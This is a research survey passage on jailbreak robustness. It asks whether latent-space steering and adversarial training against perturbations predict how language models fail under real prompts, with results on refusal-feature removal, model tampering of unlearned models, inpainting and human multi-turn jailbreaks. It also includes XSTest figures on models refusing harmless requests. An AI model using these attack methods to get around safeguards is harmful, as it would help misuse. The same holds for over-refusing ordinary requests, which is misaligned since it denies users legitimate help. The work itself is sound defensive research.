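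The function that maps prompts to latent states is surjective if prompts can produce every point in the latent space, and injective if no two prompts produce the same point.

### The argument in four steps

1. A model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. Without a limit on length there would be infinitely many, but one could still number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, which makes them countable.
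2. A latent state is a list of real numbers, and these form a continuum. A countable set of states leaves gaps everywhere.
3. Distinct prompts almost surely produce distinct states, so each reachable state belongs to one prompt.
4. Steering moves the model off the state of its actual prompt. To match another prompt, the new state would have to coincide exactly with another reachable state, and almost surely it does not.

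If the vector is random, the third step is unnecessary. Suppose a developer adds $v$ to a state $r$ at one layer. The sum equals another reachable state $r'$ only if $v = r' - r$. There are finitely many such differences, so a vector drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of equaling one of them. Real steering vectors are harder to analyze because developers compute them from the model's own activations.

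### What "almost surely" means

The third step comes from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). An event happens almost surely if its probability is one. Exceptions can exist, but their total probability is zero.

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and maps prompt A to the state $\theta^2$ and prompt B to the state $\theta + 2$. The two states are equal only when $\theta = 2$ or $\theta = -1$, the solutions of $\theta^2 - \theta - 2 = 0$. If $\theta$ is drawn from a normal distribution, the probability that it equals either value is zero.

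A real network has billions of weights, and a proof must rule out that two prompts share a state across a whole region of weight settings. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled this out by proving that transformers with smooth activation functions are real-analytic in their weights. A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series, an infinite sum of powers. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a plane has no area. The ReLU function is not real-analytic, because it is zero for every negative input but not zero everywhere.

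It was then enough to construct, for any two prompts, one setting of the weights that gives them different states. This implies that the settings that give them the same state have zero volume, so random initialisation has zero probability of picking one. Training does not bring these collisions back, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

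Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. Again they found no collisions, this time among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

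### Random, computed and adversarial vectors

Mishra and colleagues proved three theorems with the same technique. The simplest assumes that both the weights and the steering vector are random. The gap between a steered state and another prompt's state is then a real-analytic function of the weights and the steering vector. This function isn't zero everywhere, because when the steering vector is zero, it is the gap between the states of two ordinary prompts.

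Another theorem covers differences of means, the vectors that developers commonly use. Such a vector is the average state over one set of prompts minus the average over a contrasting set, as in Yu and colleagues' refusal feature. It is also a real-analytic function of the weights, so the same reasoning applies once someone shows one setting of the weights that has no collision. To construct one, Mishra and colleagues assumed that the prompts vary in length and that no token position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Taken literally, the second assumption fails for chat models, whose format puts the same tokens around every request. This gap looks repairable, because the proof needs only one suitable setting of the weights.

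In the last theorem, an adversary can choose the vector so that the steered state matches another prompt's state at one position. The two states almost surely differ at the next position, because the same vector is added there and a match would require a different one.

LAT's adversary does not face that restriction, since it chooses a separate vector for each position. Given two prompts of equal length and a large enough budget, it could add the exact difference between their states at every position of a layer. Interpretability researchers do this deliberately. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call it whole-state patching and prove that copying every position of one layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. So some perturbations do produce states that a prompt can reach, but PGD searches for high loss, and that objective does not favor these isolated points.

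### Running the model backwards

Injectivity means that a state determines its prompt, and Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the prompt from the states. The state at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. SipIt therefore tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. It tolerates errors in a state smaller than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidates. On Llama-3.1-8B with weights compressed to 4 bits, it recovered 50 ten-token prompts without a mistake, trying on average 0.21% of the vocabulary.

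Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on three small chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B). They steered them with one vector that removes refusal and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered states, but it failed at the first token on steered states for every model and prompt.

The first state depends only on the first token, so the search covers every state that any prompt can produce at that position. If none matches the steered state, no prompt of any length can reproduce the steered states position for position. However, almost any sizeable vector added at the first position would lead to the same failure. The failure also doesn't rule out a longer prompt that reproduces the later states, which matter most for the answer, at positions further along.

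Mishra and colleagues also forced a reconstruction by taking the nearest token at each position. This mostly returned the original prompt, which the model answered normally. Rounding a small embedding perturbation also gives back the original prompt, but in their experiment this happened even with much stronger steering.

### Looking for a longer prompt

Mishra and colleagues also tried many-shot prompts, which put 1 to 64 examples of compliance, taken from steered answers, before a harmful request. They measured the distance between the resulting states and the steered ones at each position.

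Llama-3.2-1B stopped refusing at 32 to 64 examples, but its states moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. They were closest when the request included no examples. On the other models the distances also rose, but only slightly. Mishra and colleagues concluded that the examples and the steering vector work by different mechanisms.

That conclusion does not follow from the distances. Suppose steering changes a state by 5 units along the refusal direction, and adding examples causes the same change plus 12 units in unrelated directions, because the prompt is now longer and covers more topics. The state with examples is then 12 units from the steered state, while the state of the plain request is only 5 units away. The examples would have removed refusal in the same way but would still look like the worse match. Yu and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks shift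 activations away from the refusal feature, so this is a real possibility.

The measure of compliance was also crude because it counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. For example, when the model with 64 examples was asked for a program to hack into a secure network, it described "a social media program to promote a secure network".

Preliminary searches with other methods found no match either. One used an automatic prompt optimiser, and another trained up to 15 free vectors placed before the request. In a third, Mishra and colleagues showed Llama-3.2-1B a steered answer and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its states at those positions still differed from the steered ones.

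### Why exact mismatch proves little

Adding a billionth to one number in the state of an ordinary prompt almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces, although the model will answer as before. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes perturbations that have no effect. If the next step multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, any change $\delta$ with $W\delta = 0$ leaves the result unchanged. These harmless states are as unreachable as the ones that make a model explain how to build a bomb, so unreachability does not distinguish a serious failure from an artefact.

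The same prompt can give slightly different states when a model processes several inputs at once, because rounding can differ from one batch to another. A test for an exact match could therefore fail even when a prompt is compared with itself, so Mishra and colleagues did not require a distance of zero in their main runs. They accepted a token when its distance was about ten times smaller than the next best token's. The useful question is how close a reachable state must be to the perturbed one, but they left approximate closeness for future work.

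Whether a state is reachable also depends on what the attacker can enter. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that GPT-style transformers are surjective when the input can be any sequence of vectors. In exact arithmetic, therefore, some soft prompt produces each perturbed state, even if no text does. The proof does not provide a practical way to find that soft prompt, and someone with the weights can perturb the activations directly.

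### Counting states in a real computer

The theorems treat activations as real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision. The state of Llama-3.1-8B at one token position consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that makes 65,536 bits, so the number of possible values is at most

$$2^{65{,}536} \approx 10^{19{,}728}.$$

Each token in a prompt is one of 128,256 possible tokens, which is about 17 bits. At roughly 3,900 tokens or more, there are more possible prompts than values the state at one position can take, so some prompts must share exactly the same last-token state. The map from prompts to last-token states is therefore not strictly injective at that length, which is well within the context windows of current models. Collision tests would not reveal this, because 343 billion pairs are a negligible share of all possible pairs.

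Later layers can read the states of the whole sequence, and for these states counting gives the opposite result. Each additional token adds 17 bits of choice to the prompt but 65,536 bits to the state, so most whole-sequence states cannot be produced by a prompt of any length, even in finite precision.

Even if there are more prompts than states, some states may be unreachable. A model that produced the same state for every prompt, for example, would reach only one. Real models may also map long prompts into a small part of the available space. Mishra and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B as in the original, but left open when collisions can occur with quantized activations.

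### Four kinds of correspondence

Suppose a latent search finds that a model misbehaves in the state $f(x)+\delta$. A real prompt $x'$ could correspond to this failure in four ways:

- Same state: $f(x') = f(x)+\delta$ exactly.
- Nearby state: $f(x')$ is close enough that the later layers respond in much the same way.
- Same mechanism: $x'$ triggers the failure through the same internal features and pathways, though its state may be far away.
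- Same behaviour: the model does the same harmful thing on $x'$, by whatever route.

Let $m$ be the margin by which the model prefers the harmful answer in the perturbed state, and suppose this margin changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Then any state less than $m/K$ from the perturbed state is close enough to cause the same failure. With a margin of 3 and $K = 2$, any prompt whose state lies less than 1.5 away would trigger it. For a deep network, however, a guaranteed $K$ is usually so large that this radius is too small to be useful.

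"Same" also needs a careful definition when applied to behaviour. *Language Models are Injective* concerns hidden states, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to next-token probabilities. Two prompts that differ only by a space would then almost surely give slightly different probabilities. For safety, "same behaviour" has to mean something coarser, such as giving working instructions for a weapon.

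Different safety claims need different kinds of correspondence:

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Someone with the weights can make the model misbehave | no prompt at all |
| Someone typing text can get this harmful result | same behaviour |
| Training against this perturbation will fix a failure that users can trigger | same mechanism, or a nearby state in the same failing region |
| A real trigger would set off the behaviour that the perturbation set off | same mechanism |
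| The model will pass through this very state in deployment | same state, up to rounding |

Almost no claim about misuse depends on the last of these. Claims about privacy are an exception. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that hidden states match prompts so exactly that storing the states is in effect storing the user's text.

Mishra and colleagues rightly warn that successful steering is not evidence that a jailbreak prompt exists. But they also claim in a caption that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", which their theorems do not show. The theorems concern states, and a prompt can still produce the same behaviour through a different state. They acknowledge this when they note that prompts and steering can both break a model's safeguards.

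The result does not affect the opposite claim, that no prompt can make a model misbehave. Proving that claim requires a search that covers every state a prompt can produce, even if it also covers states that no prompt can produce.

### Right output, unused pathway

A perturbation can produce the behaviour of a real input without using the mechanism that the input would use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a small example. Their network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs

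$$0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal from the input to the output. Changing $h_1$ does not affect the output. The dormant component, $h_2$, would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is zero for every input.

Activation patching runs a network on one input and replaces part of its state with the same part from a run on another input. If we run this network on 1 and patch in only the component along $(1, 1, 0)$ from a run on 5, the state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. But the real state for 5 is $(5, 0, 5)$, and no input makes the middle number 2. Someone who looked only at the output might conclude that the network stores its input along $(1, 1, 0)$.

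Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere together and John then hands something to someone. The model has to name the recipient, and it correctly answers "Mary". They applied distributed alignment search (DAS) to the hidden activations of one feed-forward layer. DAS learns a direction that changes the output as desired when it is patched. Patching the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the layer's entire activation vector, which contains that direction, increased the preference by 8%. They took this as a sign that the direction worked through a dormant pathway.

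Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. One of Makelov and colleagues' tests removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checks whether the effect survives. Wu and colleagues applied this test to $h_3$ in the small network, the one direction that everyone agrees carries the signal. Only 20% of the effect survived, so the test would also classify this correct direction as an illusion.

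They also found the evidence from real models weak. The direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they took as a failure to find anything. In an experiment on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so each direction probably would not work for other pairs.

These criticisms weaken the proposed test and leave it unclear how common dormant pathways are, but the arithmetic of the small network still holds. Its patched state gives the expected output, and no input can produce that state.

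Tanyel and Ayvaz examined in November 2026 why a part can have more effect than the whole. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state, so one part can have more effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. If this applies to the GPT-2 figures, the rest of the layer's activation pushed towards the correct name by about 55%.

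Such parts are common because the usual training objective for DAS rewards a larger effect without limit. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one learned direction just before the output moved the model's judgement of a film review three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the real input, most of the excess disappeared. The objective of LAT's adversary also rewards a larger effect, within a budget, so it too can reward changes that no real input would make.

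### A nearby state can still use the wrong mechanism

Grant and colleagues give an example in which the same vector changes a network's decision by two different routes. The small network classifies inputs as A or B. They add the difference between the average A state and the average B state to each of two B states, and the decision changes to A both times. In one case, the change goes through a unit that real A inputs also activate. In the other, it depends entirely on a unit that is inactive for every real input. An average over many successes would not show this distinction.

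Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether one can filter out the bad cases by their distance from natural states. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them.

On a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to their nearest natural states than those that used the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small perturbation was enough to activate the planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often required a larger one. A tight perturbation budget therefore does not guarantee that the adversary uses the same pathways as real prompts.

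Interventions found by optimisation were especially likely to go wrong. On the same task, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes relied on the planted pathways when those pathways visibly pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. On a grammar task, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%.

After the intervention, Liu and Chen force each later neuron back into the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference disappears. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed this test. The main exception came when they barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the information. On the grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of DAS's remaining successes then depended on neurons outside their normal range.

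The test rarely detects an unusual combination of neuron activations when each activation is within its normal range. When Liu and Chen planted pathways that produced such combinations, the test flagged at most 2.6% of the interventions that relied on those pathways. The clipping that Casper and colleagues used in LAT has the same limitation.

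## How well weakness in latent space predicts weakness to real prompts

Researchers can rarely tell whether a real prompt would trigger the same failure as a given latent perturbation. It is easier to test, across many models, whether those that break most readily under latent attacks also break most readily under prompts. If they do, developers could use a latent search, which takes little compute, to identify models that are likely to be vulnerable to prompts nobody has written yet.

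### Sixty-five models that had unlearned biology

Che, Casper and colleagues made this comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), using 65 versions of Llama-3-8B. Each version had gone through unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used eight unlearning methods, saved eight snapshots from each training run and added one published model. Before unlearning, the model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of this knowledge on which guessing gives about 25%.

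Unlearning can also damage a model in general, so they gave each version a score:

$$S = \frac{\text{fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy} - \text{fall in general ability}}{\text{fall that would bring accuracy down to guessing}}.$$

The best method, representation rerouting, lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points and general ability by about 1. The score is the difference between these drops divided by 45, the number of points accuracy would lose if the model were guessing, which gives 43/45, or 0.96.

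They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks:

- Five changed only the prompt. These were GCG, AutoPrompt, PAIR, a search for fluent suffixes called BEAST, and a handwritten opening that presents the questions as an answer key checked by experts.
- Two perturbed the model's numbers while it ran, one at the embeddings and the other in the residual stream at layer 5.
- Four changed the weights, by removing 15% of them (pruning), by fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, or by fine-tuning on biology papers in two different ways.

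The last six attacks are the model tampering in the title. Every attack had to work on all questions at once, which guards against simply forcing the answer to a particular question. The latent adversary, for example, learned a single perturbation for the line of text that introduces each question.

For the best snapshot from four of the methods, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was:

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
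|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |

RMU trains the model to scramble its activations on dangerous text, and ELM trains it to write as if it had never learned the subject. Adding LAT to RMU only lowered the best prompt attack's recovery from 8 points to 7.

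Che and colleagues studied how the attacks relate to one another by making a table of the gains in accuracy, with one row per model and one column per attack, and giving more weight to models that had unlearned well. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds combinations of columns that account for most of the variation. Three combinations accounted for 89% of it, which they took as a sign that different attacks exploit related weaknesses.

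That figure alone is weak evidence about latent attacks. The success rates of the five prompt attacks correlate with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, so those five columns are nearly redundant. The tampering attacks correlate less closely with each other and with the prompt attacks. The largest component mainly separates fine-tuning on biology papers from everything else.

Models that regained more accuracy under embedding or latent perturbations, pruning, or fine-tuning on harmless text also tended to regain more under the best of the five prompt attacks. Nobody had used these prompt attacks to train the models, so Che and colleagues treat them as stand-ins for attacks not yet invented. The latent search also needed less compute, with 600 forward and 600 backward passes per attack, compared with between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes for GCG.

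Two features of the data probably make the correlations look stronger than they are. The models are mostly successive snapshots of eight training runs, so the 65 models are far from independent, and Che and colleagues warn against treating their significance values as formal tests. Early snapshots have also forgotten little, which leaves little for any attack to recover. That alone would make the attacks appear to agree, although giving these snapshots less weight reduces the effect.

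### An upper limit from fine-tuning

An attack that always does at least as much damage as the worst prompt would be more useful to a developer than a correlation, because a model that survived it would be safe from any prompt. Fine-tuning on biology papers came close. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of its two forms recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues make no such claim for latent or embedding perturbations.

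The limit is also very loose. After representation rerouting, fine-tuning raised accuracy to 66%, while the best prompt reached 28%. The limit can even rank models in the wrong order, because tampering recovered more after representation rerouting than after RMU, whereas prompts recovered less.

In a stricter test, team members at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a private prompt attack that they kept hidden from their colleagues. Fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat this attack on 60 models, down from 64, and the correlations weakened. Che and colleagues name only pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text as still clearly correlated with the private attack's success. Most of the correlations were also weak when they switched to the institute's own test of biological knowledge. A tampering attack may therefore be informative about a new attack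 on the same task, but much less informative about a new task.

They also measured how much tampering attacks improve predictions for a developer who already has results from some prompt attacks. They fitted a statistical model that uses the results of a few other attacks to predict the worst result under prompt attacks, and tested it on unlearning methods left out of the fit. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.83 when tampering attacks were included and 0.77 when they weren't. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average result across prompt attacks.

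### Models trained to refuse

Unlearning removes knowledge, while most embedding-space and latent training teaches refusal. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine public versions of Llama-3-8B that handled harmful requests differently, including one trained with LAT. Three components accounted for 96% of the variation, but nine models could reveal few additional components. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the five prompt attacks, and said that nine models were too few to draw a firm conclusion.

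The success of tampering attacks correlated well with that of Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. However, Cascade generally did more damage than the tampering attacks, so even fine-tuning did not provide an upper limit on the damage from Cascade.

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) compared 33 models, including some trained with LAT and CAT. They combined six prompt attacks into one strong attacker that tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and counted a request as broken if any prompt worked. They checked how well three quick tests predicted the attacker's success: an embedding attack, prefilling the start of the answer, and making the request directly.

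Simply making the request ranked the models most accurately. Across model families, its rank correlation with the strong attacker was 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. The other two tests reached 0.79 and 0.90, and prefilling was generally the weakest of the three. Embedding attacks worked better with fewer than 50 requests, because robust models comply with a plain request so rarely that a small sample often shows no failures. They also better predicted how high the success rate would be. An embedding attack took about 5 seconds per request, compared with about 29 minutes for the strong attacker.

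A model's weakness to embedding perturbations helps predict its weakness to real prompts. But if results on plain requests predict the models' ranking just as well, the correlation may only reflect how much safety training each model has had. A model with more safety training can do better on every test even if each attack exploits a different weakness.

Results from Yu and colleagues suggest that a latent test can sometimes be more specific. Besides training against removal of the refusal feature, a method they call ReFAT, they used the same removal as an attack on six versions of Llama-3-8B, with these success rates:

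| Training | Plain request | Refusal feature removed | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 53.3% | 29.9% | 27.1% |
| Refusal training | 4.9% | 50.8% | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| LAT | 3.3% | 45.0% | 20.7% | 9.1% |
| R2D2 | 4.8% | 43.9% | 19.4% | 22.5% |
| CAT | 7.4% | 36.5% | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| ReFAT | 7.6% | 10.4% | 11.5% | 13.3% |

The six models rank in the same order by resistance to removal of the refusal feature as by resistance to PAIR. This fits the earlier finding that successful jailbreaks suppress that feature, but the match is only a hint, because there are so few models and some differ by only about one percentage point. The order under plain requests is almost unrelated to the order under PAIR, with a rank correlation of 0.03. The order under GCG matches the feature-removal order less well than PAIR's does, with a rank correlation of 0.54, mostly because the LAT model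 resists GCG best but is still easy to break by removing the feature.

### Testing beyond the expected load

Che and colleagues justify tampering tests by the safety-engineering principle that critical systems should be tested under stresses at least as severe as those expected in use. Builders, for example, design for several times the intended load. By analogy, evaluators who want to know how a model will cope with unforeseen prompts should test it with attacks stronger than any prompt.

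A model can withstand every latent perturbation within a norm budget and still fail on a real prompt whose latent state lies outside it. Passing the latent test is therefore weaker evidence than a load test on a floor, where holding three tonnes shows that the floor will hold one tonne placed in the same way. A comparable guarantee would require a true relaxation, in which the allowed perturbations cover every state that real prompts can produce. A norm budget around training prompts does not generally provide that coverage.

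Failing a latent-space test is even harder to interpret than passing one. Any model fails if its activations are perturbed enough, so a failure matters only if the perturbation was reasonably small. The perturbation may also change the activations in a way that no prompt would, which could expose a weakness that real prompts never trigger. Mishra and colleagues warn against treating steering results as evidence about prompts because almost surely no prompt produces a steered state exactly.

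Given this objection, logic alone cannot establish that a latent test works. The test can still be useful if its results track real failures across many models, as they did in the unlearning experiments. But this evidence applies only to models and attacks similar to those studied, and training against the test can undermine it. ReFAT, for example, trains a model against removal of the refusal feature. The resulting model withstands that attack far better than the LAT model does, but GCG breaks it more often.

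### Resistant to text, weak to steering

Mishra and colleagues illustrated the gap between weakness in latent space and weakness to text by running a steering attack and a text attack on the same seven models. The text attack forces the model to begin its answer with the word "Here", which often leads to "Here is how". The steering attack pushes the hidden activations away from refusal. On the original Llama-3-8B, the text attack succeeded on 93% of 572 harmful requests and steering on 99%. On a version trained with LAT, the text attack never succeeded, but steering still succeeded on 91%.

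A developer who saw only the steering result would conclude that LAT had achieved almost nothing, although it had completely stopped the text attack. The steering result could therefore be a false alarm, but one unsuccessful text attack cannot establish that no prompt triggers the failure. The "Here" attack is also narrow and requires control over the start of the answer, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

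The 91% may be inflated too, because Mishra and colleagues again counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When Yu and colleagues removed the refusal feature from an LAT-trained Llama-3-8B, judges trained to recognise harmful answers put the success rate at 45%, compared with 53% for the original model. In both studies, then, LAT gave little protection against this kind of attack. This fits the finding by Abbas and colleagues that LAT concentrates refusal in fewer directions, which makes a vector taken from the model itself more effective.

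Steering succeeded on at least 91% of requests for each of the seven models, so this test cannot help a developer choose between them, however vulnerable each one is to real prompts.

### Prompts that latent training missed

Human attackers were the first to show how much automated tests had missed. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B, including one trained with LAT. The testers used a chat interface, could not edit the model's replies, and had 30 minutes for each attempt. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least one reviewer and GPT-4o both confirmed it.

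Human attackers succeeded on more requests than six automated attacks combined against all three defences with public weights, one of which was LAT. The gap ranged from 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. Against the fourth defence, a closed model called CYGNET, human attackers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than a related defence with public weights, but people broke it more often, so a low success rate for automated attacks did not reliably mean a low one for human attackers.

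About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn. The experiment did not test people limited to one turn, so it cannot separate the effect of longer conversations from that of human ingenuity. Li and colleagues also caution that people and programs worked under different conditions. Of the four models, the LAT model took the longest to break, with successful attacks averaging 17.3 minutes. However, one tester found it only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, using the same tactics.

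In February 2026, Hu and colleagues showed that single machine-written prompts could do similar damage. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Given the start of a harmful answer, it can therefore fill in a plausible prompt for it. This attack, called inpainting, produces varied, natural-sounding prompts without using the target model's gradients.

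A test of inpainting used 100 harmful behaviours and a set of 1,024 generated prompts, and counted a behaviour as broken if any prompt worked. Inpainting broke 94% of behaviours on a Llama-3-8B model trained with LAT and 88% on one trained with CAT. Training against perturbations had left both models open to prompts that users could type.

With so many attempts, a success rate of about 0.3% per attempt would be enough to break 94% of behaviours, if each attempt were independent and equally likely to work. But the wording of the prompts made the difference, not just the number of attempts. Sampling 1,000 answers to the plain request broke only 1% of behaviours on the LAT model, and 1,000 versions of the request with scrambled letters and random capitals broke none.

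Mishra and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both tested Llama-3-8B trained with the targeted LAT of Sheshadri and colleagues. Steering appeared to make such a model comply with most harmful requests, and inpainting found prompts that elicited most of the harmful behaviours tested. The two studies used different requests and judges, so their individual failures cannot be matched, and the mechanisms may differ. Still, the steering result was a better guide to what prompts can achieve than the 0% measured under the text attack.

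### Training on prompts from a diffusion model

Hu and colleagues explain the misses by separating two sources of error in adversarial training. The adversary may fail to find the worst perturbation of a training prompt, or the training prompts may not represent the prompts that people could write. CAT and LAT work on the first problem and leave the second almost untouched. Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), addresses both:

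1. Take the start of a compliant answer to a harmful request and have the diffusion model fill in 1,000 prompts that could lead to it.
2. Run each prompt on the model to be trained, score the answers for harmfulness, and keep the 16 most effective prompts. For 100 behaviours, this gives 1,600 prompts.
3. During training, perturb the embeddings of these prompts as in CAT, with no limit on size but only 20 steps of search for Llama-3-8B, and train the model to refuse.
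4. Alongside this, penalise changes in the model's predictions on ordinary conversations.

They support the method with a theorem. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over prompts as they occur in natural language before harmful answers, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over prompts from the diffusion model. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and $\tau$ is the average total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts (0 if they are identical, 1 if they have nothing in common), then

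$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\tau.$$

The better the diffusion model imitates real prompts, the closer the training loss is to the loss on real prompts. But nobody knows $\tau$, and keeping only the 16 most effective prompts changes the distribution that the theorem applies to. The theorem also concerns an average over prompts, so a rare prompt can still break the model even when both losses are low.

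For Llama-3-8B, the shares of behaviours broken by each attack were:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Scrambled text | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

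The last column shows the share of behaviours broken by at least one attack in the test, including repeated sampling of the plain request. DAT reduced this figure to 36%, less than half the rate of the next best method. On Qwen2.5-14B, the figure was 18% for DAT and 93% for CAT.

Neither half of the method is enough alone. Training on the diffusion prompts without perturbations protected well against inpainting, but scrambled text still succeeded on 88% of behaviours. CAT has the opposite weakness. Adding perturbations to the diffusion prompts fixed the weakness to scrambled text but raised inpainting's success rate from 23% to 32% of behaviours. So perturbations protect against some real inputs that the diffusion prompts do not cover, mainly those that distort the text.

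The choice of training prompts mattered as much as their number. Raising the number per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced inpainting's success from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts, the model withstood inpainting on 39% of behaviours, compared with 78% for the most effective ones, after adjusting for compliance with harmless requests. The prompts had to draw out the harmful answer, not just sound natural.

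DAT had an advantage in this comparison because its training prompts came from the same technique as the attack that the other methods failed to stop. MixAT had looked similarly strong when it was introduced, as its developers' attacks on Llama-3-8B together broke only 15% of behaviours. Inpainting raised that to 77%. Hu and colleagues' five attacks did not directly test requests in the past tense or in other languages, the failures that had prompted their work. People holding long conversations with the model, as in the 2024 experiment, could also find failures that DAT has not covered.

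### The cost in refused requests

Latent training also made models refuse more harmless requests. XSTest includes 250 harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous. Hu and colleagues found that the original Llama-3-8B complied with 165 of them (66%) and the LAT version with 111 (44%).

Training against states that no prompt can reach could contribute to the refusal of harmless requests. LAT teaches the model to refuse throughout a region around each harmful request. If the state for "How do I kill a Python process?" lies inside the region around a request about killing a person, the model learns to refuse both, even if no harmful prompt leads to the states in between. But LAT also includes ordinary refusal training, which can make a model overcautious without any adversary. Separating the two effects requires comparing the original model with one trained only to refuse and one trained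 on the same data with perturbations.

Three studies come close to this comparison. Hu and colleagues provide it for embedding perturbations through their version of DAT without an adversary. Yu and colleagues trained three models with and without embedding perturbations and tested them on 100 XSTest requests. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri and colleagues used harmless requests written by GPT-4. The shares of harmless requests with which the models complied were:

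| Model and test | Original | Refusal training only | With embedding perturbations | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 250 XSTest requests | 66.0% | 53.6% | 46.4% | – |
| Mistral-7B, 100 XSTest requests | 92.4% | 88.4% | 83.6% | – |
| Gemma-7B, 100 XSTest requests | 89.2% | 88.4% | 87.9% | – |
| Llama-3-8B, 100 XSTest requests | 97.2% | 96.4% | 96.6% | 98.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, GPT-4's requests | 97.6% | 93.6% | 94.4% | 96.2% |
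| Llama-3-8B, GPT-4's requests | 100% | 100% | – | 99.8% |

In the first row, training on the diffusion prompts alone accounts for 31 of the 49 requests that the model stopped answering, and the perturbations account for the other 18. That would make refusal training responsible for almost two-thirds of the drop in compliance. On Mistral-7B, the two contributed about equally. In the other rows, the perturbations made little difference, and the LAT models complied slightly more often than those with refusal training alone in two of three cases. The 2.6-point advantage of LAT on Llama-2-7B is well within the variation between training runs.

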